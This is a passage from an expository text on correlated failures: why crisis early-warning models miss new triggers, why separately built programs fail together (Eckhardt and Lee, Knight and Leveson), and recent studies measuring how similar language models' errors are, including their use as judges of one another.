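Conditions before crises are often similar even when the triggers differ. In the long-run data, credit grew by an average of 6.6% of GDP over two years before a crisis, compared with 2.1% in other periods. Long-term interest rates averaged 0.3 percentage points below short-term rates before crises and 0.9 points above them at other times. Beutel and colleagues also found high house prices, heavy investment and borrowing from abroad before crises.

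Debt makes the financial system fragile regardless of what causes the first losses. A bank with $100 of assets, $95 of debt and $5 of its own capital has assets worth 20 times its capital. If the assets lose 1% of their value, it has $99 of assets and $4 of capital. To get back to a ratio of 20, it must cut its assets to $80, so a $1 loss leads to $19 of sales. When many banks sell at once, buyers become scarce and prices fall further, which causes new losses and more sales. Bad mortgages, a pandemic or a cyberattack could cause the first 1% loss, and the bank would have to sell the same $19 of assets in each case.

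This helps explain why Coppola and Clayton's network could predict trading in 2020 even though its training data contained no pandemic. The trigger was new, but investors who need cash may sell in much the same way whatever the reason. The network predicted how investors would trade in a crash, which is a different task from predicting the crash itself.

Early-warning models are better at measuring vulnerability than at predicting when a crisis will start. When Bluwstein and colleagues extended the warning period from two years to four, the score of their tree models on shuffled data fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. The score should fall much more for a model that detects a particular trigger approaching. Beutel and colleagues chose a two-year window for the start of a crisis because unforeseeable shocks may largely determine the exact quarter in which it begins.

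The warnings are useful but weak. Applying the 80% and 18% rates from the shuffled test to the 1,249 country-years gives 76 correct alarms and about 208 false ones. A crisis followed within two years in about 27% of the years with an alarm, compared with 2% of the years without one. This thirteenfold difference in risk is a good reason to make banks hold more capital, which would protect them against many triggers. But an alarm is not enough to announce that a crisis is coming, since nearly three in four were false, and the forward test produced substantially more false alarms. Bluwstein and colleagues point out that some of the false alarms may have been justified, because a government may have acted in time or the crisis may have arrived a little later.

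The trees gave no warning of six of the 49 crises, and these misses show which vulnerabilities the indicators leave out. Britain's crisis of 1890 and the American one of 1984 both involved heavy lending to Latin America, which national totals of credit do not reveal. Spain's crisis of 1977 followed the end of the Franco regime and the freeing of banks that the state had long controlled. Losses in a single industry, the railways, were central to Sweden's crisis of 1878. In each case, none of the model's indicators measured the source of the danger, although people at the time could have known about it.

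### What language models change

A language model can use knowledge that is missing from the banks' data. Its training text includes economic theory, histories of other countries and discussions of events that never happened. If asked about the twenty banks, it could identify that the exchange rate never moved, calculate how much a fall in the currency would raise repayments, and list countries whose pegs broke. The training text is in effect a second record of crises, in which many of the variables that stayed constant in the home country changed.

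This helps with identification, but the language model must still judge which of those countries resemble this one, just as a bank would have to. It may also give famous disasters too much weight. Historians write more about credit booms that ended in a crash than about those that ended quietly, so a model that learns from their writing could easily overestimate how often booms lead to crashes. Statistical models trained on every year of the record don't have this bias.

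A language model can reason step by step about a mechanism that has never operated anywhere, such as a financial crisis caused by a cyberattack. For example, an attack stops payments, companies cannot pay their staff, depositors lose confidence, banks run short of cash, and the central bank responds too slowly. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 33% chance, but that falls to 8% if each step has a 60% chance. Experts could easily disagree by that much about each step, and no past case would show who was right. The list of steps may still be useful to a bank that wants to prepare, even if the final probability is little better than a guess.

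### Hindsight

The text that gives a language model its knowledge also makes most tests on past crises unreliable, because it describes how those crises unfolded. If someone gives a current model the data for August 2007 and asks for a forecast, its training text already includes accounts of the collapse of Lehman Brothers. A forecast of a severe crisis could come from good reasoning or from memory, and the forecast alone isn't enough to tell which.

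Telling the model to ignore everything after 2007 does not reliably solve the problem. Its training may still steer it toward the facts that turned out to matter, such as those about mortgage bonds, rather than the dozens of other worries of that summer. Removing names and dates is only a partial fix, because distinctive numbers can still reveal the period. In Bluwstein's experiment, a far simpler model that had not been trained on any text could identify the year from the scrambled credit figure.

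Hindsight can also enter through the questions. In 2022, few people would have asked whether Silicon Valley Bank would fail by the following March. Someone who writes that question today picks the bank because it failed. A model could score well by giving a high probability to any disaster described in unusual detail. A fairer test would ask about every American bank of similar size, and most of the correct answers would be "no". If the model can search the web, researchers must also block pages written or edited after the supposed date of the forecast.

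Training a language model only on text from before a crisis removes most of these problems. But this is expensive, and much less text is available from before older crises, so the resulting model may reason less well than the one people want to evaluate.

### Questions with no answer yet

The cleanest way to test a model is to have it forecast events that have not happened yet. This is very slow for financial crises. Laeven and Valencia's count averages about three banking crises a year worldwide, many of them in clusters. Collecting 50 new ones would take around 17 years, and by then the model would be long out of date.

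Researchers can instead ask about many kinds of unlikely event, but they need a large number of questions. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events whose true chance is 3%. There is about a one in five chance that at most one of the events will happen, which would make the forecasts look accurate. With 1,000 questions, about 30 events would happen rather than the 10 implied by the forecasts, so the error would be clear. Questions about the same war or stock market aren't independent, so researchers would need even more of them.

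A model might pass this test just by knowing how often familiar kinds of rare events occur. To test reasoning about new causes, researchers could invent an economy with unfamiliar rules, simulate what happens when one of its constants changes, and ask the model to predict the result from a description of the rules and the earlier data. The answer would not appear in any existing text. The researchers could also run the simulation thousands of times and compare the model's probabilities with the actual frequencies, which is impossible with real crises. But the description would give the model every rule that matters, and in a real crisis the hard part may be noticing a rule that nobody has written down.

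## Why separately built models fail together

If one model misses a danger, another might catch it. Suppose ten models are each wrong on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong on the same case is 0.05^10, or about one in ten trillion.

Some software engineers were relying on this reasoning by the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that Airbus used the approach in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Boeing decided against it for the 777, because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations in which engineers catch mistakes in the requirements.

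### Why hard cases are enough

Independent teams do not guarantee independent errors, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed with a short calculation. Some cases are harder than others. Let θ be the difficulty of a case, meaning the chance that a newly built model gets it wrong. Two separately built models both fail on that case with probability θ², and averaging over all cases gives:

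chance that both fail = E[θ²] = (mean θ)² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second, the variance of θ, is zero only if every case is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. The teams in this analysis never communicate, and their models fail independently on any single case. But failures are correlated across cases, because one model's failure is a sign that the case is hard.

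Eckhardt and Lee compare this to two coins that each land tails 40% of the time in one setting and 60% in another. If both coins are tossed in the same setting, and the two settings are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent.

The effect can be far larger. Suppose every model fails on the same 4% of cases and the average error rate is still 5%, so each model is wrong on about 1% of the other cases. Two models then fail together on 4.01% of cases, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. All ten fail together on 4%, and adding a hundred more models would not lower that figure.

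Shared failures also make voting among programs less reliable. Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programs for a critical system, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and no input on which more than 10% of the programs fail. A designer who assumed the programs fail independently would use five of them to get the voted system's failure rate below one in a billion, but it would actually take seventeen.

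If each model is more likely to be wrong than right about a case, a majority vote is even more likely to be wrong. When each model independently has a 60% chance of being wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of 21 is wrong 83% of the time. A crisis whose cause is missing from every model's training data could easily be such a case.

The formula describes models on average. A particular pair may fail together less often, or never if the two models fail on entirely different cases. If the cases that are hard for one method of building models differ from those that are hard for another, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between a case's difficulty for one method and its difficulty for the other, which can be negative.

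### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to examine simulated radar points and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.

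Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson gave each program a different set so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the reference program's.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

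Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision of the comparison. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the students gave very similar answers, as we would expect if programs fail together because some parts of a problem are harder than others.

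The result started a long argument. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used casual programming, inadequate testing and a small problem. They also pointed to a later study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which programmers removed 82 faults from six programs before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

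Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that their programs had failed on only 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they conceded that the UCLA test cases may have been unusually hard. They also argued that the later study was wrong to count identical faults, because two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA researchers had not published a test of whether their programs failed independently.

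By the time of that reply, Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, including Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, had run another experiment for NASA, with twenty programs by sixty programmers from four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, its results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, which likewise covers twenty programs, gives the critics some support. Fewer than 12% of the 61 faults in those programs were positively correlated, and most of the common faults were trivial ones that proper testing would catch. As late as 2005, Lyu, who had been one of the critics, still called the correlation of faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, written with Cai and Vouk.

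By then the disagreement was mostly about how large the correlation was and whether better engineering could reduce it. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that separate versions could not be assumed to fail independently, but could still be expected to improve reliability somewhat.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Each of 23 language models from several companies wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 entry tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger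 than the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs. The worst trios failed on 419, because at least two of their three programs were wrong on each of those inputs. A vote can therefore correct errors that only one program makes, but not errors that most of the programs share.

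*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when the same language model wrote all five.

### The effective number of models

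When models forecast a quantity, such as a default rate, users often average the forecasts. If each of N forecasts has an error with variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average of M independent forecasts would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal and solving for M gives the effective number of models:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

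Twenty models with ρ = 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent models. If each forecast is typically off by one percentage point, the average of all twenty is typically off by 0.72 points, compared with 0.22 if the errors were independent. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Even with ρ = 0.1, twenty models count as only 6.9.

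The formula assumes that the models are equally accurate, every pair is equally correlated, the user takes a simple average, and the forecasts are not too high or too low on average. It also needs a value of ρ from conditions like those in which people will use the forecasts. The twenty banks might find almost no correlation between their errors in quiet years and conclude that they have twenty independent forecasts, but all twenty are still about nine percentage points too low when the peg breaks.

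Nor does the formula give the chance of a joint failure. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation could describe how programs fail together, and it is easy to construct an example that supports them. Here are two groups of ten models:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cases | 10% of cases | 2.4% of cases |
| Each model's error on hard cases | 50% | 100% |
| Each model's error on other cases | 0% | 2.6% |
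| Average error | 5% | 5% |
| Correlation between two models | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| All ten models wrong | 1 case in 10,000 | 1 case in 41 |

Both groups have an effective number of 1.9. A regulator who measured only each model's accuracy and each pair's correlation could not tell the groups apart, but joint failure is about 250 times as common in group B.

### Bad luck in the data and bad luck in training

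A person who applies for loans at several banks needs only one of them to judge the application correctly. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study the chance that every bank gets it wrong under algorithmic monoculture, where many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models with shared parts. They ask whether someone with a single dataset can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same person.

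Whether separately built models fail together depends on why each one fails. In a sample-driven failure, the data are unrepresentative for that case, so nearly every model trained on them gets it wrong. In a randomness-driven failure, the data are adequate, but the outcome depends on random choices during training, such as the starting weights. Suppose a single training run has a 10% chance of getting a case wrong. Five runs on the same data will all get it wrong one time in 100,000 if the failures are purely randomness-driven, but one time in 10 if they are purely sample-driven.

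Cohen and colleagues prove that only more data can prevent some sample-driven failures. In their construction, there is one special case among many ordinary ones. If the sample doesn't include it, every training example has the same label, and no learner can tell the special case from the other unseen cases. Guessing doesn't help much, because a model that labelled many unseen cases as special would be wrong about nearly all of them and so would no longer be accurate. For the chance of joint failure to fall below γ, the dataset must grow by a factor at least proportional to log(1/γ), however many models are trained on it.

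The same arithmetic applies to a crisis record. An event with a 2% chance each year has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of being absent from a 50-year record, and a 1.8% chance of being absent from 200 independent years. Reducing that chance to 0.1% takes 342 independent years, and each further tenfold reduction takes another 114. If twenty banks share one 50-year record, there is still a 36% chance that none of them has an example of the event in its data. If each bank had its own independent 50 years, that chance would be about one in 600 million.

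Four countries with 50 years of records each provide fewer than 200 independent years, because banking crises tend to cross borders. Even if the records include one example of the event, a model can't learn much about its effects from a single case.

Cohen and colleagues also consider splitting the data into separate parts and training one model on each. If a model trained on one part gets a case wrong with probability q, then t models trained on t independent parts all get it wrong with probability q^t. For two halves, they use an earlier theorem to show that the worst-case bound on how often both models fail is lower, by a logarithmic factor, than the usual bound for one model trained on all the data. The proof assumes that one of the candidate models is perfectly correct.

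Splitting the record between banks can't add an event that the whole record lacks. If two banks divide the 50 years equally, each bank's chance of missing the 2% event rises from 36% to 60%, but the chance that both miss it stays at 36% (0.98^25 × 0.98^25).

Their other positive result uses replicability. A training method is replicable if, with its random choices held fixed, it nearly always produces the same result from different samples. Since the sample hardly affects the result, any errors must come mainly from the random choices. A new run makes new random choices, so its errors can differ.

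Let r be the chance that two samples lead to different answers on a given case, with the random choices held fixed, and let q be the chance, below one half, that a single run gets the case wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove that for at least a fraction 1 − √r of samples:

chance that all k runs are wrong ≤ (2q + √r)^k

With q = 5%, r = 0.0001 and five runs, the bound on the chance of joint failure is about 1 in 60,000. It holds for 99% of samples, with no guarantee for the other 1%, so the overall chance of joint failure could still be about 1%. That is a fifth of the 5% figure for a single run, but achieving it takes a lot of data. The amount needed grows roughly as 1/r² or faster, so halving r takes at least about four times as much. Cohen and colleagues advise against using replicability solely for this purpose, since training each model on a separate sample usually takes less data.

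None of this helps when every training run misjudges the effect of a variable that didn't move in the record. The banks' software estimates the exchange rate's effect at about zero on every run, so q is 1 when the peg breaks, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. Even twenty thousand runs on the same record would all make the same mistake. Cohen and colleagues note that no procedure can reliably avoid joint failure in such a case without additional information.

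### What separately built models share

Differences in difficulty are enough to make models fail together even if they have nothing else in common. Most models also share some of the following:

| Shared part | How it leads to joint failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All the models lack the same cases | Twenty banks with the same 50 years under one peg |
| Base model | Models built on it inherit its gaps | Lenders that adapt the same pretrained network |
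| Objective | All the models make the errors it penalises least | Weather models that minimise squared error and forecast record heat as too cool |
| Preprocessing | Every pipeline discards the same information | Software that drops constant columns |
| Benchmark | Developers fix only the errors it reveals | Test loans from years when the peg held |
| Vendor | Many users depend on one model's mistakes | Investors who relied on the same agency's AAA ratings |

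A base model is a large network that one organisation trains and many others adapt to their own tasks. Cohen and colleagues show that sharing a base model can cause joint failure in the same way that differences in difficulty do. Suppose one base model in ten leads every lender that adapts it to misjudge a certain kind of applicant, and the other nine cause no such errors. If five lenders each pick a base model independently and at random, the chance that all five misjudge such an applicant is 1 in 100,000. If they all use the same randomly picked model, the chance is 1 in 10. Each lender's error rate is 10% either way, so none of them would notice the difference from its own results.

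Benchmarks are a less obvious source of shared failure, because testing normally makes models better. Suppose ten models are each wrong on 5% of cases. All ten get the same 1% wrong, and the other 4% are different for each model. A benchmark helps the developers find and fix all the errors peculiar to their own models, but it contains none of the cases that all ten get wrong. Each model's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, while the chance that all ten fail together stays at 1%. A second model would have corrected most of the first one's errors before the testing, but it corrects none of those that remain afterwards.

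Real tests may well work this way. About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's programs involved two or more programs, and one explanation they considered is that compilers and testing had already caught many of the faults unique to one program. Replying to critics, they argued that mistakes common among programmers are probably common among testers too. They cited a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a trade-off in which debugging makes each program more reliable but may leave the programs less diverse.

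## How alike the errors of language models are

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and most use the same basic design. Developers also test them on the same benchmarks. Asking three of them the same question may therefore give less protection against mistakes than asking three people. Since 2025 researchers have tried to measure how alike the models' errors are. Most have used multiple-choice tests, because public leaderboards already hold hundreds of models' answers to the same questions. The results depend heavily on how much agreement one would expect between models with nothing in common.

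### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' wrong answers on two leaderboards. Stanford University's HELM mostly covers models from large companies, and its questions have four options. The other leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, covers models that anyone can download, and most of its questions have ten options. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. Leaving out the questions that both got right prevents good models from looking alike merely because they are good.

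| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When two models both answered a question wrong, they usually chose the same wrong answer more often than they would have by guessing among the wrong options. This was true of every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

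However, even models that err independently can agree more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts three quarters of all wrong answers and the other two attract an eighth each. Two models that independently pick wrong answers with these odds will agree 59% of the time (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²), almost exactly the HELM figure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

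Some pairs of models agree much more than others, which tempting options do not explain. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, agreement was 7.6 percentage points higher for models with the same architecture and 6.6 points higher for models from the same company. Many models there are adapted from a few base models, such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, so models with the same architecture often also share a base model.

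On HELM, accuracy mattered far more for agreement between two models than whether they came from the same company. Models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, expected agreement rose from 60% to 74%.

Two models on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3 from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two. A customer who bought both for safety would have gained almost nothing, and could not have guessed this from the suppliers' names.

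Better models agree more often when they are wrong, but they can still share fewer errors in total because they make fewer. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 30% of questions and agree on half of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 10% and agree on three quarters. The weak pair gives the same wrong answer to 15% of all questions and the strong pair to 7.5%. But when both models in a pair are wrong, the user can tell from their disagreement that something is wrong half the time with the weak pair and only a quarter of the time with the strong pair.

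### Adjusting for accuracy

Researchers who want to compare all answers, including the right ones, have to allow for accuracy in another way. If two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions and have nothing else in common, they will still give the same answer 81% of the time. Two such models that are right on only 50% will agree 33% of the time. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure how far agreement exceeds this expected level, as a share of the most it could exceed it by:

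similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. Two models that are each 90% accurate and agree on 90% of questions score 0.46. Two models that are each 50% accurate and agree on 60% score 0.40. The two pairs are therefore about equally similar, even though their raw agreement differs by 30 points.

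The measure, called CAPA, also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. One model might give two options 49% and 51%, and another 51% and 49%. Their top answers differ, but CAPA correctly treats the models as nearly identical.

Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy, as in the study by Kim and colleagues, and the trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis also suggested that an unusual architecture may not be enough to make a model's errors different.

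Mistakes in the answer key could produce part of this trend. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and two strong models answer all of those correctly. If each model is marked wrong on 10% of all questions, and their genuine errors are independent, then the key will be wrong on about three quarters of the questions where both are marked wrong. Weaker models would be less affected, because they would often miss the true answer on the questions with a wrong key and make many more genuine errors.

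Similar errors also make one model a poor judge of another. Goel and colleagues asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without seeing the correct ones. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Meta model's, although Meta's model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model). All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same when they used one model's answers as the answer key. The judge overrated weaker models, because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them, and underrated stronger ones.

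### Forecasting errors and the shared outcome

Forecasting real events is closer to predicting crises than answering quiz questions is. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave three models 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all with outcomes known by the end of 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question, using only its title and background.

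Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The three models' errors had pairwise correlations of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", and contrasted them with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

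The figure of 0.77 needs careful interpretation because both models' errors are measured against the same outcome. If one model forecasts a 30% chance of an event and another forecasts 50%, their errors are −0.7 and −0.5 if the event happens, and +0.3 and +0.5 if it does not. The errors change sign together, however the models reached their forecasts.

Suppose the forecasts are random numbers, independent of each other and of the events, with a variance of 0.06 (a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points). If 40% of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Each error then has a variance of 0.06 + 0.24 = 0.30. The two errors share only the outcome, so their covariance is 0.24, and

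correlation between errors = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80

The errors of two random-number generators would therefore be slightly more correlated than those of Spiro's models were on average.

Real models have some skill, which changes the figure. Suppose both models' forecasts average 17 points higher for events that happened than for events that did not, with the same variances as before, and are otherwise unrelated. Their errors would then have a correlation of 0.76. The average squared error of such forecasts would be about 0.22, and Spiro's models scored between 0.21 and 0.25 on the questions they had probably not seen. So a correlation close to 0.77 could come from models that reason alike or from models with very little in common.

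Researchers could solve this problem by calculating the correlation separately for events that happened and events that did not, since the outcome is constant within each group. In both examples above, the result would be zero. For a fair comparison with people, they would also need to calculate the human figure in the same way from the same questions. Kim and colleagues' third dataset has a similar weakness. They had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés fitted various jobs, and subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. These errors had a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies, but any quirk in the human rating affects every model's error.

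Spiro's other results are better evidence of a shared error. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave an overestimate of 11 points.

### Have the models' errors spread to people?

Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had picked up the models' errors, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the human crowd's forecast just before November 2022 with its forecast after 1 February 2023. The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but both were also moving towards the truth. After Spiro allowed for this, a gap of 10 points between model and crowd was associated with a movement of only 0.2 points towards the model. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.3 points away from the model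 to 0.7 points towards it.

This is weak evidence against an effect. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the test had a 23% chance of detecting it. Spiro suggests that about 500 questions would give an 80% chance, but uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so 500 would give about 46%, and reaching 80% would take about 1,300. The test also covers little more than the first two months after the launch, and it relies on Metaculus users, who are unusually skilled. Their combined forecasts had about half the squared error of the best of the three models.

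The influence may mainly run from people to models, since the models learned from text that people wrote. Spiro compared the average errors of models and people in five subject areas, and before ChatGPT the two patterns were very similar (a correlation of 0.87). On technology, both overestimated the chance of events by 25 points. But five subject areas are very few, and models and people were again judged against the same outcomes. If unusually few of the technology events happened, both would appear to overestimate their chances.

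### Allowing for difficult questions

Question difficulty can also make independent models look alike, for the same reason that separately written programs fail together on hard inputs. Suppose two models are each right on 90% of the easy half of a test and 50% of the hard half, and that they err independently on any given question. Each is wrong on 30% of the test, so a baseline calculated from overall accuracy alone puts the rate of shared errors at 9%. The two models are actually both wrong on 13% of questions, the average of 1% on the easy half and 25% on the hard half. A baseline that also accounted for difficulty would give 13%, so there would be no excess.

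Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, asked how much of the agreement in earlier studies would survive such a correction. They used item response theory, which exam designers developed to estimate the ability of pupils and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In its simplest form:

chance of a right answer = Φ(aθ + d)

Here θ is the model's ability, d is high for easy questions, a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. The researchers fitted these quantities to the leaderboard data, subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result, and checked whether the remainders were correlated between models. They treated every answer option as a separate item, so their baseline also accounted for tempting wrong answers.

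In their first experiment, they applied four baselines to HELM and to 451 models from Hugging Face. Two came from Kim and Goel, the third accounted only for the models' ability, and the fourth also accounted for item difficulty. With the first three, most pairs of models had clearly positive correlations. Accounting for difficulty made the correlations much smaller, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. The result hardly changed when the researchers treated whole questions, rather than answer options, as the items.

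This may still be compatible with the study by Goel and colleagues, who found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not an important cause. They were explaining why similarity rises with accuracy, while Jo and colleagues were explaining why models agree so much in the first place. Difficulty could matter a great deal for the overall level of agreement without affecting the trend.

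In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues demonstrate a serious weakness in the correction. Nobody knows a question's difficulty in advance, so the method estimates it from how many models get the question wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the method will classify the questions it affects as hard and attribute the shared errors entirely to difficulty.

The researchers trained 57 models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year: 40 random forests, 15 neural networks and 2 logistic regressions. The random forests were bound to resemble one another, since they used the same method and data. But when the researchers analysed the random forests alone, the correlations between them almost vanished, because their analysis had rated many cases as extremely easy or extremely hard. The similarity between the random forests became visible as the researchers added the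 other kinds of model, and then 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random. The same happened on HELM when they began with only OpenAI's models and then added those of other companies.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any amount of agreement. Such a baseline can describe each question by the list of models that answer it correctly. Every model's result is then certain, so no correlation remains. This baseline is useless because it only reproduces the data. But every step towards it, such as adding a second kind of ability, removes some correlation, and no statistical rule determines where to stop, so the analyst has to decide which causes of agreement to count as normal.

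Jo and colleagues could not tell from the HELM data whether the models err almost independently once difficulty is taken into account, or are all so alike that the data cannot show it. In the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that matched their makers and model families, but not their overall accuracy or their strengths in different subjects. They therefore conclude that some of the similarity among the Hugging Face models is real.

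### Why shared difficulty still matters

If models fail together only because a question is hard, knowing this doesn't help a user who needs at least one of them to be right. Suppose 10% of questions are hard, each of ten models gets a hard question wrong 90% of the time, and their errors on any one question are independent. Correcting perfectly for difficulty then reduces the correlation between the models' errors to zero. Yet all ten are still wrong on 35% of the hard questions (0.9^10), or about one question in 29 overall.

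The correction is instead useful for deciding whether another model would help. Some questions are hard for everyone, such as whether a coin will land heads, and no new model will answer them better. Others are hard only for the models in the study. An analyst who applied item response theory to the twenty banks would rate every foreign-currency loan as very hard after the peg broke, because all twenty models misjudged those loans. The correlation would disappear from the results, even though a bank with data from a country whose currency had fallen might have found the same loans fairly easy to judge.

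An analyst can therefore report both how often all the models fail together and how much of this remains after allowing for difficulty. The adjusted figure should come from as varied a set of models as possible, including some trained on different data. If the only models available resemble one another, a low adjusted figure means little.

### Predicting shared errors from ordinary writing

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which models will fail together. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, about 190,000 texts. They then tested whether differences between the models' writing predicted shared errors on ten separate benchmarks.

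They measured those differences with a compression program, similar to the kind that makes zip files. Such programs save space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. If C is the compressed size of a text, and xy is text x followed by text y:

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

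If two responses compress to 600 bytes each and 900 bytes together, the distance is 0.5. If they compress to 1,100 bytes together, it is 0.83.

Two texts can also compress well together because they use the same characters equally often. To remove this effect, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes within each response, which keeps their frequencies but destroys their order. They then measured the distances between the shuffled responses and kept only the part of the original distances that these did not predict.

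Tieman and Markou asked each benchmark question five times and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases where at least one was wrong. They compared this with the rate expected by chance. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 11% of the cases where at least one is. If their answers match half the time when both are wrong, the expected rate of identical wrong answers is 5.6%. Tieman and Markou used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers match, so their baseline allows for wrong options that many models choose. But the baseline uses each model's average error rate, so errors that models share because a question is hard still count as correlated.

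Pairs of models whose writing differed more, by the compression measure, shared fewer errors. The partial rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after allowing for the models' accuracy and for differences in the meaning of their responses. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, although on six the evidence was too weak to rule out zero. The score for shared errors, adjusted for chance, fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would produce.

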